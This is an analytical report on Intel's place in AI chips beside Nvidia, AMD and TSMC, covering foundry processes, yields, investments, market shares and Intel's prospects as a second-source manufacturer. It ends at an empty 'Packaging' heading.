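# Intel's place in AI computing beside Nvidia, AMD and TSMC

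## What Intel, Nvidia, AMD and TSMC each do in AI computing

Intel is an American semiconductor company that designs processors and manufactures most of them in its own factories. Founded in 1968, it was usually the world's largest chipmaker by revenue from the early 1990s to the late 2010s. Three other companies now matter more to artificial intelligence. Nvidia, also American, designs most of the chips that train and run large AI models. AMD (Advanced Micro Devices), Intel's oldest rival in processors, competes with Nvidia in AI chips and with Intel in general-purpose processors. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) manufactures the advanced chips that Nvidia and AMD design.

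Of the four companies, only Intel both designs and manufactures chips, and two claims about its importance to AI depend on this. The first is that Intel could become a Western *second source* for the most advanced chips, a supplier able to deliver the same or an equivalent part if TSMC cannot. The second is that Intel's success or failure affects how much the world's most powerful AI systems depend on a few companies.

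### From design to data center

AI data centers use two main kinds of processor. An *AI accelerator* is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, mainly multiplying very large tables of numbers, which it spreads over thousands of small units working at once. Most accelerators are GPUs (graphics processing units), which developed from chips for drawing video games. Google's TPU is instead a *custom chip*, an accelerator that Google developed for its own use. A *server CPU* (central processing unit) has far fewer cores, but each is much more versatile. It runs the operating system, prepares data, sends work to the accelerators and runs ordinary programs, including those that AI agents use. Intel's server CPU is Xeon and AMD's is EPYC. Roughly speaking, Intel sells a great many chips for AI data centers but hardly any accelerators.

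Nvidia's engineers had to design the circuits of the Blackwell GPU, announced in March 2024, for a particular factory. TSMC gave them a *process design kit* (PDK), the files and rules that describe how transistors and wires behave in one manufacturing process and how closely engineers may pack them. The engineers would have to redo much of the physical design before an Intel factory could make the chip. AMD designs its Instinct accelerators and EPYC processors the same way. Neither Nvidia nor AMD owns a leading-edge factory.

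TSMC then prints the design onto silicon wafers 30 centimeters across, in dozens of layers, over several months. A *process node* is one generation of this technology. Newer nodes pack more transistors into the same area and use less energy for each calculation. Node names used to be measurements but are now closer to brand names. Intel's current nodes are 18A and an improved version, 18A-P, with 14A to follow. *Leading edge* means the newest nodes in production or about to enter it. *Risk production* is the stage before mass production, when small batches are made to prove the process. 18A-P reached this stage in the second quarter of 2026, according to Intel's results for that quarter.

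*Yield* is the share of chips on a wafer that work. It drops quickly as chips get bigger, because a bigger chip is more likely to contain a flaw. In the simplest model, yield equals e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit area. At one defect per ten square centimeters, a chip of one square centimeter yields about 90%, while a chip of eight square centimeters, roughly the size of each half of a Blackwell GPU, yields about 45%. Designers can still sell many flawed accelerators by switching off the damaged units, so a yield figure is hard to interpret without knowing the chip's size and whether these salvaged chips count as working.

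A finished Blackwell GPU is two large chips side by side, with eight stacks of memory around them. *Advanced packaging* joins such pieces into one unit, with connections dense enough for them to behave like a single chip. TSMC's method for AI chips, CoWoS, mounts the pieces on a thin intermediate layer that carries the wiring. Intel's main method, EMIB, instead sets small silicon bridges into the base of the package, under the edges where two chips meet. Citing supply-chain sources, Chen (2026) reported in *Intel reassigns global fabs, eyes early 14A and EMIB-T AI wins* that Intel is also working on EMIB-T, Foveros (which stacks chips vertically) and hybrid bonding. A customer can buy its wafers from TSMC and its packaging from Intel.

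Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn mount the packaged GPUs on boards with CPUs, networking and cooling, and cloud companies and AI labs install the finished systems. Nvidia's largest Blackwell systems use a CPU that Nvidia designed, but its eight-GPU server, the DGX B200, uses two Intel Xeon CPUs. Intel also lists Vector Core Compute as a customer, whose cloud service combines Xeons, Blackwell GPUs and accelerators from the startup SambaNova.

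| Company | AI accelerators | Server CPUs | Leading-edge manufacturing | Advanced packaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Designs them; market leader | Designs them (Grace, Vera) | None | Buys it, mainly from TSMC |
| AMD | Designs them (Instinct) | Designs them (EPYC) | None | Buys it, mainly from TSMC |
| TSMC | None of its own | None of its own | For customers only | CoWoS, for customers |
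| Intel | Designs them, on a small scale | Designs them (Xeon) | Mostly for its own products | EMIB, for itself and customers |

### Rival, supplier and customer

Intel's relation to AMD is the simplest, because both sell x86 CPUs to the same buyers. Intel introduced the x86 design in 1978, and most PC and server software is still written for it. AMD spun off its factories in 2009, and TSMC has manufactured the computing cores of EPYC since 2019, so Xeon's competition with EPYC also pits Intel's factories against TSMC's. In the autumn of 2026, Intel was limited more by output than by demand. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called increasing the supply of Xeon an immediate priority, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026), in a quarter when revenue from data-center products rose 78% from a year earlier.

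Intel both competes and works with Nvidia. They compete in accelerators, though on very unequal terms. Intel has sold a line called Gaudi, and in October 2025 it reported that it had given details of Crescent Island, a GPU for inference (running trained models). They also compete in server CPUs, since Nvidia's Grace and Vera processors do work that an Intel Xeon would otherwise do. But Intel also sells Xeons for use alongside Nvidia's GPUs, and the two companies have been developing chips together since September 2025.

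Under that agreement, which NVIDIA and Intel (2025) announced on 18 September, Intel designs and manufactures custom x86 CPUs that connect to Nvidia's GPUs through NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed link between chips. Intel will also sell PC processors that contain Nvidia graphics components, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to invest $5B in Intel as part of new chip partnership* (2025). The plan covers several generations of products. The deal puts Intel's CPUs in Nvidia's racks, but the announcement included no order for Intel to manufacture Nvidia's GPUs, so TSMC keeps the production of these accelerators, by far the most valuable part of the rack.

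Intel would have to match TSMC to be a second source, and it is also a TSMC customer. In 2021 Intel began in earnest to run its factories as a *foundry*, a business that manufactures chips for other companies. It has attracted few outside customers so far, and in 2025 nearly all the revenue of its Intel Foundry segment came from other parts of Intel, judging by the eliminations in its full-year accounts. TSMC manufactured the main computing chips in Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake, Intel's PC processors of 2024, and in the Gaudi 3 accelerator. Intel returned to making the main chip itself with its next PC processor, Panther Lake, which uses its 18A process, but it still lists external foundries among its supply chain dependencies.

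### How Intel fell behind, and who invested in it

Intel's manufacturing lead lasted until the middle of the 2010s. For its 10-nanometer node, due around 2016, Intel tried to shrink too many features at once with older lithography machines, and it did not ship the node in volume until 2019. TSMC had begun mass production on a comparable node in 2018. In 2019 TSMC adopted extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique that made further shrinking practical, about four years before Intel sold a product that used it. In July 2020 Intel admitted that its next node was also late. Intel missed GPU computing during much of the same period. Nvidia released CUDA, the software that lets programmers use a GPU for general calculation, in 2007. Intel cancelled Larrabee, its planned graphics chip, as a consumer product in December 2009. In 2012 a neural network trained on two Nvidia GPUs won the main image-recognition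 contest by a wide margin, and researchers moved to Nvidia's hardware. Intel bought the AI-chip startup Nervana in 2016, but in early 2020 it dropped Nervana's chips for those of Habana Labs, the maker of Gaudi, which it had bought two months earlier. By the time ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, developers had been writing software for CUDA for fifteen years, and Nvidia could have TSMC make its chips with better manufacturing technology than Intel had.

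In 2024 Intel lost $18.8 billion. Between August and December 2025 three outside investors bought new shares in it, or agreed to.

| Investor | Announced | Amount | Shares | Latest reported holding | Share of Intel at that holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | August 2025 | $8.9 billion | 433.3 million | 433.3 million, some in escrow (November 2026) | about 8.6% |
| SoftBank | August 2025 | $2.0 billion | about 87 million | about 87 million (June 2026) | about 1.7% |
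| Nvidia | September 2025 | $5.0 billion | 214.8 million | 161.1 million (September 2026) | about 3.2% |

The percentages in the table use the 5,043 million shares Intel had outstanding in June 2026. The 9.9% usually given for the government's stake, including in Intel's announcement, is its 433.3 million shares as a percentage of the share count before the deal. With the new shares included, the stake was nearer 9%, and the later sale of shares to Nvidia diluted it further.

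The government bought its Intel shares with money that Intel had expected to receive as grants. In 2024 Intel had won a $7.86 billion award under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, for its sites in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. By the time Intel (2025) announced the share agreement on 22 August, it had received $2.2 billion in CHIPS grants. Under the agreement, the government used the remaining $5.7 billion, along with $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program to supply chips to the Department of Defense, to buy shares at $20.47 each. In exchange for the equity, it gave up its rights to reclaim the $2.2 billion or share profits on it.

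The government's stake gives it little formal control. According to Intel's statement of the terms, the government has no board seat or special rights to information, and it votes with Intel's board apart from limited exceptions. It also holds a five-year warrant to buy a further 5% of the company at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51%. The warrant makes a sale of the factories expensive for Intel's other shareholders, and it is the clearest sign in the contract that the government wanted Intel to keep them.

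Intel's announcement described the investment as a mark of the administration's confidence, but documents from a shareholder lawsuit suggest a less friendly deal. Drawing on WIRED's reporting, Stan (2026) writes in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* that a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The board's minutes recorded that the proposed terms were "not, in their current form, attractive to the company". Two days later the directors approved the deal. Earlier that month President Trump had called on Tan to resign over his ties to China. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A judge will hear the case on 10 December 2026. Whatever the court decides, the stake is good evidence that Washington wants Intel to keep its factories,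 but it is not a reliable guide to what a willing buyer thought the company was worth.

SoftBank and Nvidia chose to buy stakes in Intel. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor that controls the processor designer Arm, announced its $2 billion purchase in the same week as the government's deal. Parameter estimated that stake at about 2% of Intel. Intel recorded the investment in the third quarter of 2025. Nvidia paid $23.28 a share, and Intel reported the sale complete in the fourth quarter, which gave Nvidia about 4.3% of the company at the end of the year.

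The government and SoftBank appear to have kept the shares they bought. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, still credited the government with all 433.3 million shares in November 2026, worth about $61 billion at the June peak and $24 billion by early November. Some of these shares, those tied to the Secure Enclave money, go into escrow, and the Commerce Department receives them as Intel does the work and collects the cash. Because Intel owes a fixed number of shares, it records a loss when the share price rises. These losses totaled $13.6 billion in the first half of 2026, which largely explains how Intel could report a second-quarter net loss of $11.0 billion despite an operating profit of $1.8 billion. SoftBank held 86.95 million shares at the end of June, according to 권 (2026) in *엔비디아, 경쟁사 인텔 주식 42조원어치 보유*, which at $23 a share accounts for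 its whole $2 billion investment.

Nvidia has sold a quarter of its stake in Intel. Its filing of 16 November 2026, covered in EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s Filing Shows 7.7 Million More SpaceX Shares* (2026), lists 161.1 million Intel shares at the end of September, 53.7 million fewer than in June. Intel's share price was around $140 at the start of the July–September quarter and $120 at the end. Any average sale price above $93 would have returned Nvidia's entire $5 billion investment, so Nvidia could have sold without losing faith in Intel. The sale was well timed, because the price had fallen to about $54 by 17 November, as AktienCheck's *Intel-Aktie* (2026) noted, though that was still more than twice what Nvidia paid.

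## Intel's AI revenue and market share beside Nvidia's and AMD's

Intel's share of the AI market depends heavily on the measure. In autumn 2026 it had about 6% of the combined data-center revenue of Intel, Nvidia and AMD, which covers everything they sell for data centers, including CPUs and networking equipment. Intel does not report revenue from AI accelerators separately in its results. Another measure is AI computing power, the total operations per second that the world's accelerators could perform, regardless of price. The most detailed public estimate of it does not list Intel.

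### Data-center revenue

Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. AMD's data-center segment brought in $8.5 billion, up 97%, according to Blackwood (2026) in *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*. Intel's Data Center and AI segment (DCAI), which sells mostly Xeon CPUs, brought in $7.3 billion. Its revenue rose 78%, the segment's fastest growth in 15 years, according to Martin (2026) in *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record*.

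| Company | Data-center revenue, autumn 2026 | Growth in a year | Implied revenue a year earlier | Share a year earlier | Share, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $107.6 billion | 110% | $51.2 billion | 85.9% | 87.2% |
| AMD | $8.5 billion | 97% | $4.3 billion | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| Intel | $7.3 billion | 78% | $4.1 billion | 6.9% | 5.9% |
| Total | $123.4 billion | 107% | $59.7 billion | | |

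Dividing each company's revenue by its growth factor gives its year-earlier revenue, which for Intel is $7.3 billion divided by 1.78, or $4.1 billion. The three-company total grew by 107% and Intel's revenue by 78%, so Intel lost a percentage point of share during its best data-center growth in 15 years. AMD also lost a little share. Nvidia's data-center revenue grew by $56.4 billion in the year (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*), almost eight times DCAI's revenue for the whole quarter.

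Intel's share will probably fall again next quarter. Nvidia forecasts total revenue of $130 billion, up 12%. Intel forecasts $15 billion to $16 billion, down from $16.5 billion, and expects its PC sales to fall by 20%, according to Martin (2026), in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*. At the middle of that range, Intel's revenue outside PCs would grow by about $0.6 billion. Even if all of that growth came from DCAI, the segment would grow by only about 8%.

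The comparison has flaws, but none large enough to change the conclusion. Nvidia's quarter ended a month after Intel's, and its data-center revenue was growing by 21% a quarter. Counting two thirds of Nvidia's latest quarter and one third of the one before lowers its revenue to about $101 billion and raises Intel's share to 6.2%. The same adjustment raises the year-earlier share to about 7.3%, so Intel's share still fell. The segments also cover different products, since Nvidia's includes a lot of networking equipment and AMD's combines CPUs with GPUs. The total leaves out Google and Amazon, which design accelerators for their own data centers, and Broadcom, which earns money by helping Google produce its chips. Including them would reduce Intel's share.

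### Server CPUs and AI agents

Intel's growth comes mainly from server CPUs. These had been a poor business for several years because cloud companies spent their money on GPUs and designed some of their own CPUs, while AMD took customers from Intel. The research firm SemiAnalysis says Intel stagnated in that period because it lacked a competent accelerator. AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps, then raised demand for CPUs.

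When a chatbot answers a simple question, accelerators do nearly all the computing, but an agent also needs CPUs. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The model, running on accelerators, writes a command to search the code. A CPU runs the search, and the model reads the result and writes a correction. A CPU then compiles the program and runs its tests, often inside a separate virtual machine, and the cycle may repeat dozens of times. A company that runs thousands of agents at once needs enough CPU cores for this work, or its much more expensive accelerators will sit idle.

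Nvidia's DGX B200 server has one CPU for every four GPUs, and its GB200 systems have one for every two. An executive at a systems integrator told Martin that agents are creating a need for one CPU per GPU, although the executive's own corporate customers were not yet building such data centers. The large models behind most agents still run on accelerators, so more agents mean more sales for Nvidia as well as for Intel. Wheatley (2026) writes in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* that agents run more efficiently on CPUs than on GPUs, which is true of the tools agents use but not of these large models.

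Shipments support this story, though Intel and AMD have an interest in telling it. Manufacturers shipped 8.13 million server CPUs in the third quarter of 2026, up 23% from 6.59 million a year earlier, according to *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined* (Peddie, 2026). Mercury Research, which also tracks CPU sales, found a rise of 20%, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025*.

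Intel's data center revenue has grown much faster than the number of server chips it sells. *Intel's CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (Martin, 2026) cites Mercury data showing that server CPU shipments rose by nearly 20% in the second quarter, while AMD gained 7.3 percentage points of share and Intel fell from 72.8% to 65.5%. Intel therefore shipped only about 8% more server CPUs than a year before, yet it reported a 59% rise in revenue for its Data Center and AI group (DCAI). Custom chips account for some of the difference, but most of it must have come from higher prices and a shift to more expensive models. Some of that gain could disappear once supply catches up with demand.

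Tan told analysts in October that he was disappointed that Intel had not met demand for its CPUs, and named three obstacles. The yield and production time of the Intel 3 process, which Intel uses for recent Xeons, still need to improve. The industry is short of the substrates that Intel's EMIB packaging requires. And an explosion at an Intel factory in Israel killed two workers and shut the plant, which will reduce shipments of older server CPUs in the fourth quarter. Intel's shares fell by more than 30% the day after the results, which Wheatley attributes to the weak forecast and doubts about supply. AMD says it has secured the wafers and packaging it needs, and expects its server revenue to double in 2027.

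Intel still sells more server CPUs than AMD, though its lead depends on the measure.

| Measure of x86 server CPUs | Quarter of 2026 | Intel | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units, Mercury Research | Third | 64.5% | 35.5% |
| Units, Jon Peddie Research | Third | 65.9% | 34.1% |
| Units, Mercury Research, adjusted for embedded CPUs | Second | 53.6% | 46.4% |
| Revenue, Mercury Research | First | 53.8% | 46.2% |

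The latest Mercury share comes from *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (Lilly, 2026). Intel counts CPUs embedded in networking and storage equipment as data-center chips, and AMD does not. When Mercury removed this difference from the second-quarter figures, Intel's lead shrank from 31 points to 7. The revenue shares, from Tom's Hardware's *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue*, are also close. AMD had about a third of the units in that quarter, so it earned roughly 70% more per chip than Intel, partly because Intel's total includes the embedded CPUs, which tend to be cheaper.

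All these shares exclude CPUs based on the rival Arm design, such as Nvidia's Grace and Vera and the chips Amazon makes for its own cloud, so Intel's share of all server CPUs is lower than in the table. AI companies that buy x86 CPUs do not always choose Intel. Kovar (2026) reports in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that OpenAI chose AMD's EPYC to run alongside its first custom accelerators. Intel has also won business, including a multiyear Xeon collaboration with Oracle's cloud division and ten long-term supply agreements, one of them with Google.

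### Accelerator revenue

Nvidia divides its data-center revenue into computing and networking. Computing made up 80–85% of it in recent years, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates AI chip sales. At that share, Nvidia earned about $86 billion to $91 billion from computing products in the autumn quarter. That figure includes some CPUs, software and cloud services, but most of it comes from accelerators and the systems built around them.

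AMD reported record growth in Instinct revenue without giving an amount, but a reasonable guess is $2 billion to $4 billion, a few percent of Nvidia's figure. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said server CPU sales to both cloud companies and other businesses had more than doubled. The whole segment grew by 97%, so the rest of it, mainly Instinct, must have grown more slowly than the CPUs. If AMD still had 46% of x86 server CPU revenue, and Xeon accounted for all of DCAI's $7.3 billion, then EPYC earned about $6.3 billion and Instinct at most $2.3 billion. But Xeon accounts for only part of DCAI, which would lower the estimate for EPYC and raise the one for Instinct. AMD's CPU share has probably risen, which would have the opposite effect.

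AMD expects much more from Instinct. Su reportedly said Instinct's revenue could exceed $30 billion in 2027, an average of $7.5 billion a quarter. There is some evidence for this forecast, since AMD began shipping its MI455X accelerator in volume in the third quarter, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle are already running models on the first racks.

Intel's closest equivalent is a custom-chip business whose revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, though Martin gives no dollar figure. These chips do different work from Google's TPU. Intel had built the business on networking chips, including processors that take over network and storage tasks from a server's CPU, and in the second quarter it added a security processor for the firewall maker Fortinet. The growth is therefore weak evidence that Intel is gaining ground in accelerators.

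### From Gaudi to the GPU D-Series

In April 2024 Intel forecast accelerator sales of more than $500 million in the second half of that year, mostly from its new Gaudi 3. In October Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive, said Intel would miss the target, and blamed the change from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3 and software that customers found hard to use. Sales of $500 million would have equaled about half of one percent of Nvidia's computing revenue in the fiscal year to January 2025, which Epoch AI puts at $102.3 billion.

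Falcon Shores was to be Gaudi's successor. Intel first planned it as a combination of CPU and GPU, then changed it to a GPU alone, for release in 2025. In January 2025 Intel decided to use Falcon Shores only as an internal test chip and to concentrate on a later product, Jaguar Shores, which it would sell as part of a complete rack. Selling racks made sense, since large customers were already buying Nvidia's chips that way. But the decision left Intel without a new data-center accelerator in a year when Nvidia's data-center revenue was growing by tens of billions of dollars.

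Intel's next attempt is the GPU D-Series, formerly Crescent Island. Intel published its specifications on 12 October 2026: up to 480 gigabytes of memory, 1.5 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and 1.3 petaflops (1.3 million billion operations per second) in the 8-bit number format common in AI. It draws 350 watts, and its air-cooled card fits an ordinary server slot. Intel intends it for inference, especially with large models, long inputs and many simultaneous users.

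Intel's D-Series uses an unusual type of memory for an AI chip, the LPDDR5X common in laptops and phones. It costs less per gigabyte than the high-bandwidth memory in Nvidia's and AMD's main AI accelerators, but it is slower. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of about 3.35 terabytes per second. The D-Series has six times that capacity but less than half the bandwidth.

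A language model produces text one *token*, or word fragment, at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's parameters from memory. At one byte each, 300 billion parameters take up 300 gigabytes and fit on a single D-Series card, as Intel advertises. Reading them all at 1.5 terabytes per second takes a fifth of a second, which limits a single user to about five tokens a second, roughly the speed at which people read. In practice the card can produce more tokens in total, because it can serve many users from one reading of the parameters and many current models use only some of their parameters for each token.

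The D-Series could suit a company that wants to run a large open model in an existing server room without paying for Nvidia's racks and liquid cooling. It is a much less plausible choice for training frontier models, and Intel does not offer it for that purpose. Its success will also depend on software, and weak software hurt Gaudi. According to *Intel's Q3'26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026), Intel demonstrated support in October for Muse Spark Open, a model from Meta, but the D-Series was still an upcoming product. Intel had said a year earlier that customers would receive samples in the second half of 2026, so significant revenue before 2027 is unlikely.

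### Share of AI computing power

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts sales of different accelerators into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. For each type of chip, Epoch AI divides its maximum number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips sold. One Google TPUv7 chip, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Most of the estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

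By this measure, Nvidia accounts for over 60% of all available AI computing power, and Google and Amazon account for much of the rest, according to Epoch AI. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* uses the same unit to break down shipments in the fourth quarter of 2025. Its shares differ somewhat from those for all chips in use because they cover only new chips delivered that quarter.

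| Designer | Shipments, fourth quarter of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share of listed total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |
| Intel | Not listed | Not listed |

Intel also sold accelerators, but the table omits them because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest designers. Epoch AI estimates that the five in the table account for the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. Intel's Gaudi chips are part of the small remainder, along with Meta's and Microsoft's custom chips. Intel's share is probably well below AMD's 5%, but nobody has published a good estimate.

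The D-Series would have to sell in large numbers to change this. Each card delivers 1.3 petaflops, against about 2 for an H100, so it counts as roughly two thirds of an H100-equivalent. To reach 1% of the shipments in the table, Intel would have had to deliver about 69,000 cards in three months, and the market has grown a great deal since then. H100-equivalents also exclude server CPUs, so the millions of Xeons that Intel sells each quarter don't add to its share, even when they are used to run AI agents.

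## Can Intel be a second source for chips now made by TSMC?

Intel could become a second supplier of leading-edge chips from about 2028, but as of December 2026 it is not yet one for AI accelerators. Intel makes its own processors in volume with its newest process. But no company has publicly committed to making a large AI chip in Intel's factories, and Intel earns less than 1% as much from outside customers as TSMC does.

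### What a second source is

IBM chose an Intel processor, the 8088, for its first personal computer, launched in 1981. IBM did not want to depend on one supplier, so in 1982 Intel signed an agreement licensing AMD to make the same chips. Because AMD worked from Intel's designs, its chips fitted the same socket and ran the same software, and IBM could switch suppliers without changing the computer. The arrangement depended on Intel's willingness to share its designs, and in the mid-1980s Intel decided to keep its 386 processor to itself. AMD did not release its own version until 1991.

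Nvidia owns its designs and could take them to Intel without TSMC's permission, but it would have to re-engineer them for Intel's manufacturing process. It could reuse the code that describes what a chip's circuits compute, but not the transistor layout, signal timing or ready-made blocks such as memory interfaces, which are specific to each process. Intel's 18A process also delivers power through the back of the wafer, while TSMC's comparable N2 process delivers it from the front, among the signal wires. This difference affects both the layout and how the chip sheds heat.

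TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in January 2026 that designing a complex chip for a new process takes two to three years, and that raising production takes another one or two. Wei has an interest in making switching away from TSMC sound hard, but Intel's own timetable for its coming 14A process is only a little faster, running from an early design kit in 2026 to volume production in 2028.

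A company can use two foundries for one product if it pays to design the chip twice. Apple did this in 2015 with the A9, an iPhone chip that Samsung and TSMC made in slightly different sizes. If TSMC's factories in Taiwan stopped tomorrow, Intel could make only the chips that customers had already designed for its process. It could not start making Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which are designed for TSMC's.

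### What "Western" means

A chip supplier can be Western because its factories are in the West, a Western company controls them, or Western engineers develop the technology. Intel meets all three criteria. It makes 18A chips in Arizona and develops its processes mainly in Oregon.

TSMC's Arizona plants meet only the first condition, but they are already making AI chips. The first plant has produced 4-nanometer chips in volume since late 2024, and Nvidia showed a Blackwell wafer from it in October 2025. TSMC plans to start 3-nanometer production at the second plant in 2027, and to use its 2-nanometer process, N2, and its successor, A16, at the third by the end of the decade. It expects about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometer and more advanced chips to eventually be in Arizona. TSMC develops these processes in Taiwan, and Taiwanese officials have said its overseas plants should stay two generations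 behind those in Taiwan.

What a buyer needs from a second source depends on the danger. A buyer worried about tariffs or an earthquake in Taiwan mainly needs a factory somewhere else. In a long blockade of Taiwan, TSMC's Arizona plants could keep making their existing chips if they still got materials and spare parts, but they would be cut off from most of the engineers who develop the next process. Intel's claim to be a second source is strongest in this case, although it too relies on Asian suppliers, notably for the substrates on which it mounts its chips.

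### 18A and 14A beside TSMC's processes

On dates alone, Intel has nearly caught up.

| | Intel | TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| Newest node in volume production | 18A, since late 2025 | N2, since late 2025 |
| Next step | 18A-P, risk production since June 2026 | A16, scheduled for the second half of 2026 |
| Following generation | 14A, volume planned for 2028 | A14, volume planned for 2028 |
| Yield of 18A and N2, KeyBanc estimates | 85% | 90% |
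| Revenue from outside customers | $293 million, second quarter of 2026 | $30.6 billion, average quarter of 2025 |
| Capital spending for 2026 | More than $20 billion | $52 billion to $56 billion, as planned in January |

Intel and TSMC are less evenly matched than the dates suggest. The research firm TechInsights estimated in early 2025 that TSMC's N2 fits about 30% more transistors into a given area than Intel's 18A, so the same design would take up more silicon at Intel. Intel designed 18A mostly for its own processors and is promoting 18A-P to outside customers. 18A-P offers better speed and power use and can reuse 18A designs.

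14A matters more for AI accelerators because customers can plan for it from the start. In July, Tan and Zinsner (2026) said in *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* that 14A's defect density and transistor performance were both better than 18A's were at the same stage. They expect risk production of Intel's own 14A products in the second half of 2027. Blackwood reported that Intel released version 0.9 of the 14A design kit in October. That version is close enough to final for customers to begin serious product design. By Wei's estimate, a customer that started then would reach volume production between late 2029 and late 2031. A customer that had already worked with the earlier version could get there sooner.

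### Yield and volume

Tan said in November 2026 that 18A yield was "now at 70%". *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) notes that he did not say which measure of yield this was. *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit* (LaPedus), written after Intel's July results, quotes a higher estimate from John Vinh, an analyst at KeyBanc Capital Markets. Vinh put 18A yield at 85%, up from 65% a quarter earlier, compared with 90% for TSMC's N2 and 50–60% for Samsung's equivalent. Yield probably did not fall by 15 points in four months while Intel was cutting its costs, so Tan and Vinh were probably using different measures.

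The difference matters a great deal for AI chips because they are so large. Suppose all these figures were for a chip of about one square centimeter, roughly the size of the main chip in Intel's Panther Lake. In the simple e^(−AD) model, the yield of a chip eight times as large equals the small chip's yield raised to the eighth power.

| Yield at 1 square centimeter | Yield at 8 square centimeters |
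|---|---|
| 70% (Tan's figure for 18A) | 6% |
| 85% (Vinh's estimate for 18A) | 27% |
| 90% (Vinh's estimate for N2) | 43% |

A five-point yield gap on a small chip becomes a 16-point gap on one the size of half a Blackwell GPU. Actual yields would be better, because designers can salvage many flawed chips. But 18A's success with PC processors is weak evidence that Intel could make large accelerators at a competitive cost.

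Volume is a less serious obstacle than it looks, because AI accelerators need fewer wafers than their revenue suggests. The investment bank Piper Sandler expects Intel to equip a 14A factory for 20,000 wafers a month, at a cost of about $10 billion, according to TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm are all reportedly...*. Press estimates put TSMC's N2 capacity at around 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. One wafer holds about 65 chips of eight square centimeters. If 45% of them work, each wafer supplies 14 or 15 GPUs of Blackwell's two-chip design, and Intel's factory could make almost 900,000 a quarter. Nvidia shipped the equivalent of about 1.3 million Blackwell GPUs in the last quarter of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 2.96 million H100-equivalents.

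So a single 14A factory could matter to the supply of AI chips if it made nothing else and had enough memory and packaging. But it would probably make many other chips too, since Intel plans to use 14A for its own products first and could not make enough Xeons in 2026. The explosion at Intel's Israeli plant showed how little spare capacity the company has. *인텔, 3분기 매출 증가에도 주가 급락...PC 침체 4분기 전망이 발목* (권, 2026) lists the explosion among the reasons for Intel's weak fourth-quarter forecast. An outside customer would want to know whose orders Intel would cut after another such disruption.

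### Who has signed up

Tan announced on 18 November 2026 that Intel had "just signed the first customer" for 18A. Intel's chief technology officer, Pushkar Ranade, later said the customer would use 18A-P. Intel has not disclosed the customer's name, the order size or the kind of chip. Stan (2026), in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*, points out that the Japanese chip designer Socionext had already said in August it would develop chips on 18A-P, and that Intel did not explain how the new deal differs.

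Other reported customers are better known, but the evidence for them is weaker.

| Company | Reported business with Intel | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed customer | Chips on 18A-P | Intel says it has signed |
| Socionext | New chips on 18A-P | Socionext announced it |
| Apple | Low-end Mac and iPad processors on 18A and 14A | Vinh cites supply-chain sources; neither company has confirmed a deal |
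| Microsoft | EMIB packaging for an Azure chip | Both companies announced it |
| Amazon and Google | EMIB-T packaging | LaPedus reports it |
| AMD, Nvidia, Qualcomm and Tesla | Evaluating 14A | Piper Sandler reports it; none has announced a commitment |

Piper Sandler's note, which TechSpot covered in September, lists eight companies that were evaluating 14A: Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Qualcomm and Tesla. Evaluating a process means studying its design kit and perhaps making test chips, which costs little compared with developing a product. These companies would have reason to do it even if they only wanted a better price from TSMC.

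Vinh goes further than Piper Sandler and believes Intel has already won business from AMD, Nvidia, Marvell, Microsoft, Micron and OpenAI. LaPedus cautions that it is unclear whether this business is manufacturing, packaging or both. If Vinh is right and even two or three of these deals include manufacturing, Intel's position is much stronger than its public announcements suggest.

Intel's record with announced customers is a reason to wait for products. In 2021 it named Qualcomm as a customer for 20A, the process before 18A, and in 2024 it decided not to put 20A into production. Microsoft said in February 2024 that it would make a chip on 18A. If the customer Tan announced in late 2026 was the first for 18A, Microsoft's announcement had produced very little by then.

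### Packaging

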